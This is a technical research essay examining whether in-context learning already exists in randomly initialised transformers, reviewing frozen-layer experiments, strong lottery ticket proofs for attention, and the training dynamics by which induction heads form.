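Freezing a transformer's random layers and training only its embeddings greatly reduces how much it can memorise, which suggests that the random layers don't already hold most of what a transformer needs. Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer networks of width 128 on up to 262,144 arbitrary associations, each linking a pair of numbers to a third. The fully trained network memorised 80.5% of them, or 2.88 bits per trained parameter, while the random transformer memorised 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trained parameter. The per-parameter figures account for the random transformer's smaller number of trainable weights, so the embeddings must be an inefficient place to store this kind of information.

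Freezing the MLPs probably causes much of the loss. In a similar test, Dong and colleagues measured 2.98 bits per trained parameter in a standard transformer, 2.25 when they froze the query and key matrices, and 1.13 when they froze the MLPs.

Random transformers are similarly inefficient at language modelling. Zhong and Andreas trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. A random transformer of width 512, with about 10 million trainable weights, reached a loss of 2.64. A fully trained network of width 32 did about as well with 0.7 million weights, and larger fully trained networks reached 1.35. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic but made little sense. Random models with two layers did better than those with four.

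These failures don't undermine the recall result, because matching a marker and copying a value is one short procedure that works for every sequence, whereas arbitrary associations and natural language require a network to store many separate facts. The failures do limit how far the result extends to large language models, which are deep and have to both carry out such procedures and store facts.

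### Whether the ability was already there

The recall networks trained on ten million sequences, in 10,000 steps of 1,000 sequences each. In that time, gradient descent could have used the embeddings to find an existing circuit or to build most of a new one. Trained embeddings can contain part of the solution. In modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder, training arranged the embeddings of the numbers around a circle, as it does in fully trained networks. That arrangement is a large part of the method and was not present before training.

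Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove in *Fixed Universal Transformers* that a wide enough random transformer can almost surely imitate any smaller one, given the right embedding. They compare the embedding to a program and the frozen transformer to a general-purpose computer that runs it. A general-purpose computer does not already contain every program it can run, so by this analogy the result does not show that in-context learning is present at initialisation.

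Liu and colleagues trained embeddings for random transformers and also for hand-built ones, whose weights are mostly zeros with a few ones and look nothing like a normal initialisation. Both kinds reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy on balancing parentheses and on k-hop induction, in which the network repeats the induction lookup k times. If such different fixed weights work as well, the success of random weights is weak evidence that they contain an induction circuit. Liu and colleagues suggest that much of a transformer's power may lie in its input representation.

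However, the baseline that adds up all earlier tokens failed at recall, so the embeddings aren't enough on their own. The frozen part must at least supply attention that depends on content. The embeddings also can't store the answers, because the pairs change with every sequence. These results suggest that the architecture supplies a way to compare and move information, random weights supply enough variety to make it usable, and training supplies an encoding that lets the model use it for recall.

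This supports the extractable-circuit claim, though much of the extraction is learning. It doesn't support the claim that particular heads have a head start, because nearly any set of random weights works. As Zhong and Andreas acknowledge, it also leaves open whether the mechanisms they found develop gradually into those of a fully trained network or whether full training uses different ones.

One way to test whether ordinary training uses the random circuit would be to train a network normally until ICL emerges, then reset its internal layers to their initial values and keep the trained embeddings. If recall survived, ordinary training would have been using that circuit. If recall failed, which seems more likely, the internal weights must have changed in ways that recall depends on, although the network might still have started from the random circuit. Repeating the test on earlier checkpoints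 would help to settle whether it did.

### Freezing the queries and keys

Dong and colleagues froze less of the network, fixing only the query and key matrices and training everything else, including the value matrices, MLPs and embeddings. On a recall task with up to 30 pairs, this model reached 97.0%, compared with 100% for a standard transformer. The query was the same token as the earlier marker, so the separate query tokens in the 2024 experiment were not essential, at least when more of the network can learn. One trained model again had a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second.

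Dong and colleagues also built a model called MixiT, in which the attention pattern itself is random and fixed, so each position always mixes the other positions in the same proportions, whatever tokens they hold. All its other weights were trainable, but it reached only 11.2% accuracy on recall. Freezing the query and key matrices is therefore much less restrictive than it sounds, because training can still change the attention patterns by changing the input to those matrices.

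Freezing the queries and keys did little harm in language modelling too. On a dataset of educational web text, the log perplexity (lower is better) was 3.05 for the standard model, 3.16 with frozen queries and keys, and 4.08 for MixiT. On Wikipedia articles, the gap between the standard model (2.78) and the one with frozen queries and keys (3.07) was larger. Dong and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards forming specialised circuits. This claim is about how easily a transformer learns such circuits, and doesn't require them to exist before training.

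In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) found the opposite for in-context classification. They gave a two-layer network 32 labelled points from two overlapping clusters, whose positions changed each time, and asked it to label another point. The ordinary network reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the best possible classifier. With the query and key matrices frozen, accuracy fell to 49.6%, about chance. They infer that the network has to learn its own measure of similarity.

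| Experiment | Frozen at random values | Trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Andreas, recall | All attention heads and MLPs | Token and position embeddings, output layer | 100% |
| Dong and colleagues, recall | Query and key matrices | Everything else | 97.0% |
| Dong and colleagues, recall with MixiT | The attention pattern | Everything else | 11.2% |
| Chaudhry and Gadkari, classification | Query and key matrices | Value and output matrices, and probably the MLPs and input projections | 49.6% |
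| Chaudhry and Gadkari, classification | All attention matrices | MLPs and input projections | 50.4% |

The disagreement may come from the form of the input. It can't come from the amount of frozen weight, since the network with the most frozen layers did best. In the recall tasks, every token has its own vector, which training can adjust to suit the random heads. In the classification task, each point is a list of 16 numbers, and one linear map turns all such lists into vectors of width 128, so training can stretch and rotate the space of points but can't set each point's vector independently. That map has about 2,000 weights, compared with 262,144 in the token embeddings of the 2024 recall model.

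Training difficulty is at least as likely a cause. The frozen classification networks were at chance even on their training data, so they never began to learn the task. The same architecture also fell to chance with nothing frozen when the points and their labels were given as separate tokens, and it reached only 53.3% when a fifth of the context labels were wrong. The unfrozen network seems to have been close to the limit of what it could learn in 20 epochs, and freezing the queries and keys may have been enough to stop it from learning the task.

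In principle, this task doesn't need selective attention. The first layer's MLP could combine each point with its label, and the second layer could average the results over the whole context and then use its MLP to compare the query with that average. Random query and key matrices with small weights produce almost even attention, which suits averaging. Chaudhry and Gadkari's result shows that their training procedure didn't find a solution with frozen queries and keys, but it probably doesn't show that no such solution exists. Dong and colleagues searched over training settings for each kind of model, and a similar search would be a sensible next step here.

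*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) reports another failure of frozen random layers. A thin trained interface connected sequences of bits to a frozen random transformer with six layers. When copying sequences of length 30, the random network got 28% to 31% of the bits wrong, where guessing gives 50%. Layers taken from a trained language model and frozen in the same way got 18% wrong. On a harder task that applies a fixed rule to a row of bits, the random network stayed close to chance. It was 5,376 dimensions wide, so width alone doesn't make random layers useful. Its greater depth and restricted input may both have contributed to the failure.

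### Partly random transformers

The term "random transformer" can also mean something much narrower. *Asymptotic Study of In-Context Learning with Random Transformers Through Equivalent Models* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) analyses regression from examples in the context, using a model in which only the first layer of an MLP is random and the second is trained. The MLP receives a summary of the context that includes the product of each example's input and output, averaged over the examples. The experimenters build this summary into the model, so the step that gathers information from the examples isn't random. The model is useful for studying how an MLP improves ICL, but it can't show whether random attention supports ICL.

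At the other end of the range, training can adjust every layer without changing the random weights themselves. Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, froze a random matrix W in each layer and added a small trainable correction:

output = βWh + (α/r)BAh

Here h is the layer's input, and A and B are thin trainable matrices whose product has rank at most r. The number β is trainable, and α is a fixed scale. The embeddings, output layer and any layer normalisation were usually trainable as well. Across nine benchmarks, including tests on language models with 900 million parameters, these networks reached 96% to 100% of the performance of fully trained networks with only 0.5% to 40% of the parameters trained.

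That is a weaker test of latent ability than embedding-only training, because the corrections can build new connections in every layer and, with a high enough rank, BA can represent any matrix. The benchmarks also don't isolate ICL. The more relevant finding is that the particular random weights hardly mattered. Weights from 22 families of random distributions gave statistically indistinguishable accuracy, but redrawing the weights during training made performance much worse. Training evidently adapts to whichever random weights are used, if they stay fixed. Hazan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which transformers that alternated frozen random layers with trainable ones matched or beat ordinary transformers at translation and at filling in missing words.

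Small corrections are not always enough, and their placement seems to matter. *3D Cell Morphology--Clinical Text Contrastive Learning with Voxel Swin Transformer* (2026) describes a random vision network for three-dimensional images of cells, with rank-8 corrections only in its attention layers. The layers that take in the image and reduce its resolution stayed frozen at their random weights, as did the input weights in the recall networks where only the output layer could learn. The vision network scored at chance on every later test, and it gave eight images of differently structured cells almost identical vectors, with cosines between 0.93 and 0.99.

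## Proofs that random networks contain the circuits

We can get useful behaviour out of frozen random weights by training an encoding or by deleting some of the weights. Several proofs show that a large enough random network contains, after suitable deletions, a close approximation of any smaller network of a given size. So if a small transformer can learn in context, some much larger random transformer contains a close approximation of it. This proves the strongest form of the extractable-circuit claim, but it is much weaker evidence that in-context learning is latent than it first appears.

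### Lottery tickets with and without training

Frankle and Carbin's original procedure ends by retraining the subnetwork from its starting weights, so a winning ticket is a good starting point that still needs training. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often repeat the cycle of training, deleting and resetting, and that some reset the weights to their values from early in training rather than from the start.

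A strong lottery ticket works without the final training. Ramanujan and colleagues, who proposed the idea in 2020, found such tickets with an algorithm called edge-popup. It scores every weight, keeps those with the highest scores, and uses gradient descent to improve the scores while the weights stay fixed. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), Ramanujan and colleagues showed that a random Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a smaller trained classifier, ResNet-34.

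Edge-popup doesn't change any weights, but it still involves a great deal of learning, because it uses labelled data and gradients as ordinary training does. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing the mask, which marks the weights to delete. They used small random networks that classify pictures of clothing into ten types, and applied every mask to the same untrained weights.

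| Method of choosing the mask | Weights deleted | Accuracy with untrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 90% | 8.9% |
| SNIP, which selects weights before training | 90% | 9.5% |
| The original procedure, without the final training | 90% | 64.2% |
| Edge-popup | 90% | 77.7% |
| Double-scoring | 81.3% | 82.7% |

The first four rows have the same random weights and the same number of deletions, so the whole difference between 8.9% and 77.7% comes from the mask. Even the original procedure, which learns its mask while training the weights, produces a mask that is useful when the weights are reset to their initial values.

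Christopherson and colleagues consider the existence of strong tickets settled and extracting them the hard part. With edge-popup, the share of each layer to keep must be set in advance, and even a network with 950 weights in three layers has more than 18 million possible combinations of shares. Their method selects a fixed number of scores from a pool of real and dummy scores, so the share kept in each layer can change during the search.

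### Subset sums

The proofs use the fact that a sum of several random numbers can often get much closer to a target than any one of the numbers can. Suppose we draw 20 numbers at random between −1 and 1 and want to approximate a target such as 0.3. The closest single number will typically miss by about 0.05. But the 20 numbers have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and most of the subset sums fall within a few units of zero, so the closest sum typically misses by only a few millionths.

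Each additional number doubles the count of subsets and roughly halves the error. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes only on the order of log(1/ε) random numbers, compared with about 1/ε when picking the closest single number. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, took the precise version of this result from a 1998 theorem by George Lueker. With high probability, a single set of random numbers has a suitable subset for every target between −0.5 and 0.5.

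To apply this to a network, consider a single target weight w, which multiplies an input x. In the random network, x reaches the output through a layer of hidden units. Unit i multiplies x by a random weight uᵢ, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by another random weight vᵢ. For positive x, only units with positive uᵢ contribute, and the output is

x · Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ

where the sum runs over the units that survive the mask. Choosing those units so that the sum comes close to w is a subset-sum problem. Units with negative uᵢ do the same job for negative x. Repeating this for every weight turns each layer of the target into two layers of the random network.

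Pensia and colleagues proved that a large enough random network very probably contains an approximation of every target network of a given width and depth. It is enough for the random network to be twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the target's size and the required accuracy. The result holds when the targets' weight matrices don't stretch any vector and the inputs are bounded. The random weights can come from a uniform or normal distribution, among others. An earlier proof by Malach and colleagues, which approximated each target weight with the single closest random weight, needed a far wider network.

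They also tested the subset-sum step on a trained network that recognises handwritten digits. They replaced each of its 397,000 weights with the sum of a subset of about 21 random numbers, and accuracy stayed at 97.19%. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, even though they already had the trained weights as targets. Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

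### The theorem for attention

Attention needs a different argument, because a head multiplies its input by a query matrix and a key matrix and then compares the results. A mask can't turn a single random matrix into an arbitrary one, since each entry can only keep its random value or become zero. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, avoided this problem by noticing that only the product of the two matrices affects the attention scores. If Q and K are the query and key matrices, the entry of QKᵀ that links input coordinates a and b is

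Σₖ QₐₖKᵦₖ

with one term for each dimension of the head's keys. A mask can remove terms from this sum, so a wide random head again offers a subset-sum problem.

The entries share weights, so the masks have to keep their problems separate. One way is to divide the key dimensions into d groups, where d is the input width, and let each input coordinate feed only its own group of queries. The mask on the keys can then choose a separate subset for every entry. Each group needs only logarithmically many dimensions, which explains the form of the width in the theorem. The same method works for the value and output matrices, which also appear only as a product.

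The theorem compares a target attention layer, with H heads and arbitrary weights, with a random layer that has the same number of heads and the same input width d. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that none of the target's matrices stretches a vector. The random value and output weights are uniform between −1 and 1. The query and key weights have a range n^(1/4) times as wide, where n is the key width, which cancels the usual division of attention scores by √n. If the keys and values have width

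n = O(d log(Hd^(3/2)))

then, with high probability, some mask makes the random layer's output close to the target's at every position. Greater accuracy adds a term to the logarithm. The error bound doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, and unlike the fully connected case, the random network needs no extra attention layers.

The result extends to whole transformers, including their attention layers, residual connections and fully connected layers, as long as they have no normalisation layers. Errors build up from one block to the next, so the required width can grow with the square of the number of blocks. The target can be a transformer that learns in context, so a wide enough random transformer that reads the same token vectors contains an approximation of the target's induction circuit.

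However, "wide enough" is a demanding condition. In the network that Singh and colleagues retrained without heads 1, 4 and 7, d is 64 and H is 8, so d log(Hd^(3/2)) is about 530, before allowing for the unknown constant or the required accuracy, while each head has only eight dimensions. The theorem gives a sufficient width, so narrower networks may also contain the circuit, but it doesn't prove that this one did.

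Otsuka and colleagues checked the theorem on a task in which a single attention head estimates how fast a point is moving around a circle. Across 100 random heads at each width n, the error after masking fell roughly as 0.8 exp(−0.06n), halving with about every 12 extra dimensions. The error stayed bounded as sequences grew longer, but it increased with the number of blocks. They calculated the masks directly from the target's weights.

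They also used edge-popup to find masks for random GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text, without any target network. Enlarging the random query and key weights by a factor of about 2.8, which is n^(1/4) for these models, brought the loss down closer to that of trained models. Larger and smaller factors did worse.

Experiments had already provided evidence for strong tickets in transformers. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) generated one layer of random weights and used it for every layer of a translation model, with a different learned mask for each one. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one.

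| Model | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One random layer, random embeddings | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| One random layer, trained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| One random layer of twice the width, trained embeddings | 34.14 | 25.24 |
| Fully trained transformer | 34.66 | 27.51 |

The trained embeddings came from ordinary translation models, so the last random model didn't get all its ability from masks. A model with separate random weights in each layer did no better than the one that reused a single layer, which would be surprising if the random weights held the circuits in any specific sense. The models also did best when the mask kept about half the weights, the fraction that allows the most possible masks.

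### Finding an encoding or a prompt

Masks are not the only way to extract a chosen function from a random transformer. The universality theorem in *Fixed Universal Transformers* uses an embedding instead. For attention-only transformers, Liu and colleagues showed that the imitation is exact, with probability 1, if the random transformer has as many heads and layers as its target and an embedding width at least of order

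m = Θ(Hᴸ · max{d, d_in})

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the target's heads and d_in is the width of its input. The factor Hᴸ appears because information can take Hᴸ routes through the network, using one head per layer, and the embedding has to hold a separate block of numbers for each route. The proof also covers residual connections and some types of MLP, but not standard layer normalisation.

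To find the embedding, one multiplies the target's trained matrices together along every route, does the same for the random matrices, and solves a system of linear equations to make the two sets of products agree. For a target the size of Singh's network, without normalisation, the formula gives an embedding width of 6,624. The embedding would contain about 424,000 numbers, nearly 13 times as many as the target's 32,768 attention weights.

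In Hsu and Lai's prompting theorem, the prompt vector pᵢ for a known point xᵢ with value yᵢ must satisfy W̃pᵢ = vᵢ. The matrix W̃ comes from the random weights, and vᵢ contains xᵢ/h², −‖xᵢ‖²/2h² + β and yᵢ. The constant β raises the attention to the prompt enough to make the query's attention to itself negligible.

| Result | What one chooses | What one has to know and compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pensia and colleagues, fully connected networks | A mask | The target's weights; a subset-sum problem for each |
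| Otsuka and colleagues, attention | A mask | The target's merged matrices; a subset-sum problem for each entry |
| Liu and colleagues, attention-only transformers | An embedding | The target's weights; one large linear system |
| Hsu and Lai, one attention layer | A soft prompt | Values of the target function; a small linear system for each prompt vector |

All four constructions start from a known solution and adapt it to the random weights, whereas training has to find the solution.

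Gradient descent can fail to find an encoding even where the theory suggests one exists. On the simplest induction task, Liu and colleagues trained embeddings for random attention-only transformers and reached only 29.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 20%. They think the network has enough capacity and the optimisation failed. The fully trained version did even worse, at 8.4%, so the task was hard to learn in that architecture even when all the weights were trained. With residual connections and layer normalisation, the random transformer reached 96.1%, but the theorem does not cover networks with normalisation.

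Hsu and Lai similarly found that in a network whose embedding and output weights were random too, their calculated prompts worked as well as the statistical method they imitate, while training prompts by gradient descent produced nothing useful. They attribute the training failure to numerical problems caused by very large attention scores. In the version with a fixed embedding, trained prompts did slightly better than calculated ones.

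### How much the random weights contribute

The proofs apply to any function that a network of the target's size can compute, not only to ICL. By the same argument, a random network that contains an induction circuit also contains circuits that copy the wrong label or always output the first label. Random weights don't even favour the right label over the wrong one, because reversing the sign of a head's output matrix gives an equally likely set of starting weights in which the head suppresses whatever it would have promoted. The proofs therefore don't distinguish ICL from the many abilities that transformers never develop.

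Most of the information that picks out one function is in the mask. In a rough calculation with 20 random numbers and a tolerance of 0.01, about one subset in 200 has a sum close enough to a typical target weight, so identifying a suitable subset takes between seven and eight bits. Writing the weight down directly, as a number between −1 and 1 to the same precision, takes between six and seven bits, so specifying it through the random numbers saves no information.

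Pensia and colleagues prove a lower bound that supports the same point in general. A network with p weights has 2ᵖ masks, and there must be enough masks to approximate every target separately. For linear functions with d inputs and d outputs, approximated to error ε, this requires on the order of d² log(1/ε) random weights, which is also roughly the number of bits needed to describe one such function. *No Free Prune* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about ordinary tickets, that a mask learned from data adds to a sparse network's effective number of parameters, so counting only the surviving weights underestimates how much the network has learned.

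A defender of latent ability could accept all this and reasonably reply that some circuits are still easier to extract than others, which makes the question one of degree. Extraction does depend on the architecture and on the distribution of the random weights. The larger query and key weights helped in GPT-2, normalisation helped the embedding-only transformers, and Shen and colleagues got worse translations when they switched to a different standard initialisation. If an induction circuit takes less searching to find in transformers than in other networks, transformers have a bias towards ICL before training.

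But such a bias comes from the architecture and its initialisation, so nearly every seed would share it. Also, a circuit that is easy to find by masking may not be easy to reach by ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights gradually and cannot directly delete half of them. One could test this by training only masks on Singh's two-layer network, for the usual few-shot task and for a control task that needs an equally complex circuit. If the few-shot task needed much less training, and the same held when all the weights were free to change, the reply would have good support.

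### Why removing heads doesn't contradict the proofs

Singh and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that typical starting weights lie close to an ICL solution. This is compatible with proofs that random networks contain one, because the subnetwork that solves the task can be far from the starting weights. A mask that deletes half of a network's weights, without regard to their size, moves the network by about 71% of the length of its weight vector. The resulting subnetwork may still perform the task perfectly.

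The proofs also do not depend on particular heads. Removing three of the 20 random numbers leaves 131,072 subset sums, which are still close enough together to approximate most moderate targets. Singh and colleagues' retrained network shows that five first-layer heads are enough for ICL, so five sufficiently wide random heads, with a wide enough second layer, would contain a version of that solution. The theorems therefore suggest that a usable mask would exist both before and after heads 1, 4 and 7 are removed. They do not establish whether gradient descent would learn ICL in either network, or how long it would take.

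## How initialisation decides which induction circuit forms

A proof that a random network contains an induction circuit doesn't show whether gradient descent will reach one, how long it will take, or which circuit it will reach if several are possible. For a simple enough transformer, a few equations largely answer these questions. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used just three numbers to describe how an induction head forms. Musat and colleagues (2026) then analysed competition between circuits in a similar way.

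### An induction head from zero weights

The 2025 work began with an ordinary two-layer, attention-only transformer with one head per layer, trained to recall a label from eight item-label pairs. Rewriting its trained weights in terms of tokens and positions showed one dominant pattern in each part of the network. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the query with what the first had retrieved, and the output layer read out the token the second had retrieved.

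To explain this pattern, Muşat and colleagues built a simplified network whose weights all start at zero. Every item and label is a random vector, redrawn for each sequence, so there is nothing to memorise. The position vector of each label is a fixed rearrangement of its item's position vector, which gives the first layer a consistent link to learn. For vectors of length D, the network has 28D² weights, or 7,168 when D = 16. They proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is.

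The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the items and labels in the same way produces data that is just as likely as the original, so the average gradient can't favour any direction among them. This leaves only updates that treat all directions alike, such as strengthening the match between every vector and itself.

Only three of the 19 numbers became large in the experiments. The first, α, is how strongly the first layer attends from a label to the item before it. The second, β, is how strongly the second layer matches the query with the retrieved item, and the third, γ, is how strongly the output layer reads out the retrieved label. Together they form an induction head. When only these three could change, the head formed at about the same time or slightly earlier, so the other 16 didn't have to change for it to form.

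With N pairs in the context, the three numbers start to change at roughly these rates:

dγ/dt = 1/N

dβ/dt = γ/(2N²)

dα/dt = βγ/(2N²)

When all three parameters are zero, only γ has a nonzero gradient. An untrained head attends evenly, so it retrieves an average of everything in the context. That average contains a little of the correct label, which the output layer can use to lower the loss.

Once γ has grown, matching becomes useful, because the untrained first layer already copies a little information about each item to its label. With eight pairs, the last label gives 1/15 of its attention to its own item. As β grows, stronger first-layer attention to that item becomes more useful, so α grows too. Muşat and colleagues proved that, for long enough contexts, the three numbers always emerge in the order γ, β, α, assuming the query always refers to the last pair.

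A longer context weakens the signal for matching in two ways. The correct label makes up a smaller part of what the query retrieves, and the item makes up a smaller part of what its label retrieves. The time to emergence therefore grows with the square of the number of pairs, N, so doubling N makes it about four times as long. The same scaling appeared in experiments where only the three numbers could change.

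In the three-vector model of the loss plateau, training can't leave the point where everything is zero. This network can, because uniform attention already provides a training signal for γ. An induction head forms even though no head starts with an advantage and the starting weights contain no lottery ticket. Random starting weights are therefore not necessary for an induction head to form with one head per layer, although several heads in a layer would still need them to specialise. The untrained network does contribute something useful, a faint trace of each item at its label, but this trace comes from the architecture rather than from weights that happen to be favourable.

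### The invariant manifold

Musat and colleagues extend the analysis to deeper networks, nonzero starting weights and data that a network can partly memorise. They identify an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that training never leaves once inside. Training there is like a ball placed exactly on the bottom line of a symmetrical valley, which can roll along the valley but has nothing to push it up either side.

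On this manifold, a network's weights are a combination of simple actions. An attention head can match a token with itself or with its usual partner, and a position with itself or with an earlier position. The second layer can also apply these actions to what the first layer retrieved. A two-layer network with one head per layer therefore has 28 directions: four for the first layer, 16 for the second and eight for the output.

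The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The embeddings of different tokens and positions are orthogonal, so they don't interfere with one another.
- Each head's value and output matrices are fixed, and write into a part of the residual stream that no other head uses.
- The network has only attention layers, and the query and key matrices of each head form a single trainable matrix.
- Each update follows the population gradient, which is the average over all possible data and not over one batch.

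The paper also discusses how the result might extend to MLPs, layer normalisation and trainable value matrices, though it only sketches the last of these. Keeping every head's output separate requires a wide residual stream, because the number of separate parts is (1 + H)ᴸ for L layers with H heads each. That is four parts for the two-layer network here, but 81 for the Omniglot network of Singh and colleagues. The Omniglot network's residual stream has only 64 dimensions, so the theorem can't apply to it exactly.

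The theorem also doesn't prove that training moves the weights towards the manifold when they start outside it, as ordinary random weights do. In the experiments the weights did align with the manifold, which suggests that the description is useful beyond the cases the proof covers.

### The induction head as a winning ticket

In the main two-layer experiment, each context has four pairs and a query. Common tokens have a usual partner that the network can memorise, but rare tokens keep getting new embeddings, so the network can only learn their partners from the context. Only four of the 28 directions grew much. Three of them, α, β and γ, again form an induction head. The fourth, δ, performs in-weights learning (IWL) by linking the query directly to its usual partner in the output layer.

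The experimenters checked these roles by deleting everything from the trained network except chosen directions. They tested in-context learning (ICL) using only rare tokens, and in-weights learning (IWL) using common tokens with the right answer left out of the context.

| Directions kept | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 77% | 22% |
| α, β, γ and δ | 76% | 14% |
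| α, β and γ | 75% | 10% |
| δ | 1% | 99% |
| Any two of α, β and γ | 0% to 5% | 0% to 6% |

The stored associations were almost perfect on their own, but the whole network answered only 22% of the IWL test correctly. The induction head probably outweighed them by promoting a token from the context, which is always a wrong answer on this test. An ability can therefore be present in a trained network and hardly show in its behaviour. Here a simple deletion revealed it, but nobody has revealed ICL in an untrained transformer so easily.

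Musat and colleagues then retrained the network and, after every step, removed any change outside the four directions. The network learned much as it did in normal training. They call the induction head a winning ticket because this small part of the network learns by itself about as well as the whole. They compared the two using only one seed, but the result is consistent with the similar one from 2025.

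This is a much looser kind of lottery ticket than Frankle and Carbin's, which did worse with new starting values. The four directions don't depend on the starting values of the trained weights. The direction of α comes from how the network encodes positions, and the direction of δ comes from the list of which tokens go together. Anyone who knows the task and the fixed parts of the network can write down all four before training. Musat and colleagues also don't report whether particular starting values along these directions were needed, and the 2025 network worked with zeros.

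The directions are small at initialisation. The two-layer network has three trainable matrices of 128 × 128 weights. If such a matrix is random, any one direction accounts on average for one part in 16,384 of the matrix's squared length. Training therefore has to supply nearly all of the size that α, β and γ need to form a working circuit.

The route from small weights to an induction head is short and self-contained, and one could still call it latent. It helps explain why transformers learn induction so reliably, but it is a property of the architecture and the task, not of particular heads.

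### How stored associations slow down ICL

In the two-layer network, δ grows before the induction head does because it is a single number that lowers the loss on its own, whereas α, β and γ have to develop together. Queries that the network already answers from memory produce almost no error, so they contribute almost nothing to the ICL gradient.

Musat and colleagues prove how large this effect is. Let f_r be the share of tokens that are rare, and let f_v be how often a common token appears with something other than its usual partner. When δ is fully developed and the vocabulary is large, the ICL gradient is multiplied by

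f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

Suppose 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens have an unusual partner 20% of the time. The factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so 28% of the gradient remains. The other 72% would have come from common queries with their usual partner, which the network can already predict from memory. If the gradients for α, β and γ all shrank by this factor from the start, plain gradient descent would take about 3.6 times as long to form the induction head.

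If f_r and f_v are both zero, the factor is zero and ICL receives no gradient. This agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's finding that ICL never forms if a network memorises everything first. In less extreme cases, the theorem predicts that ICL is delayed but still forms.

Repeating the relevant pair has the opposite effect. If it appears b times in a long context, the ICL gradient is about b times as large. Three copies would raise the factor in the example from 0.28 to 0.84, which offsets most of the reduction. Both results describe the slope of the training loss as the three parts of the induction head grow together, so they predict the direction of a change better than its exact timing.

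The 28% figure also holds only if the vocabulary of common tokens is large. If it is small, a query's usual partner will sometimes appear in the context by chance, as part of an irrelevant pair. The paper estimates the resulting error as the number of pairs times the share of common tokens, divided by the number of common tokens. With four pairs and 16 common tokens, as in the experiment, and the 90% share from the example, the error is about 0.23, nearly as large as the factor itself. In the experiment only 10% of tokens were common, so the error was much smaller, but memorisation could also remove no more than a tenth of the ICL gradient. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how much memorisation can slow ICL.

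### Why memorisation helped on the Omniglot task

Memorisation only hinders ICL in this model, but on the Omniglot task, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) also helped to build a second layer that ICL could use. The difference probably comes from how memorisation works in each case. The direction δ maps the query directly to the output without attention, so learning it produces nothing an induction head can use. CIWL, like an induction head, has to find a label in the context and copy it.

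It is less obvious why the Omniglot network learned CIWL and almost no pure IWL, but one possible reason is lack of space. Musat and colleagues' network gives each token its own orthogonal direction, so a single matrix can store every partner without interference. The Omniglot network has to fit 12,800 classes into 64 dimensions. Singh and colleagues suspect that its eight second-layer heads store the associations in superposition, as overlapping patterns that partly interfere with each other. These patterns may be too imprecise to pick out one label from 12,800 but good enough to choose between the two labels in the context.

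One could test this by training a much wider network on the Omniglot data. If it learned pure IWL, and ICL appeared later or not at all, the cooperation between strategies would look like a consequence of limited capacity. The fixed value matrices in Musat and colleagues' network may also matter, because they leave fewer learned parts for the strategies to share.

### Three circuits in a three-layer network

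The clearest evidence that starting weights can determine which induction circuit forms comes from a three-layer network with one head per layer. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so there are three possible pairs. Musat and colleagues trained this network entirely on rare tokens, which made ICL the only solution, and confined training to seven directions. Primes mark the versions of α, β and γ that involve different layers.

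| Previous-token head | Induction head | Directions used | Starting values that favoured the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | α, β, γ | Large β together with large β″ |
| Layer 1 | Layer 3 | α, β′, γ′ | Larger β |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 | α′, β″, γ′ | Large β″ |

The experimenters gave β and β″ random starting values between 0 and 0.6 and set everything else to zero. They repeated this with several thousand seeds, stopping each run when the loss fell below 0.5 or after 12,000 steps. To identify which circuit had formed, they kept only one circuit's three directions at a time in the trained network and checked which circuit gave the lowest loss.

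Each circuit prevailed in its own region of a map of the two starting values. The boundaries of the layer 2–3 circuit's region were very sharp, so a small change in a starting value could change which heads performed induction. The seed probably also changed the training sequences. If so, the order of the data had little influence away from those boundaries.

The initial size of a circuit's own directions only partly predicts whether that circuit forms. The layer 2–3 circuit tended to form when β″, which it uses, was large. But the layer 1–3 circuit was more likely to form when β was larger, even though it doesn't use β. The layer 1–2 circuit does use β, but it also seemed to require a large β″, which belongs to the competing layer 2–3 circuit.

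The circuits' shared parts explain some of this. The layer 1–2 and layer 1–3 circuits both need a previous-token head in layer 1. In the 2025 equations, the growth rate of α is proportional to β, so a large β should speed up the formation of that head, which the layer 1–3 circuit can then use. The layer 2–3 circuit conflicts with both of the others. It needs the layer 2 head to attend to the previous token, while the layer 1–2 circuit needs that head to match the query. The layer 2–3 and layer 1–3 circuits also need the layer 3 head to match different things.

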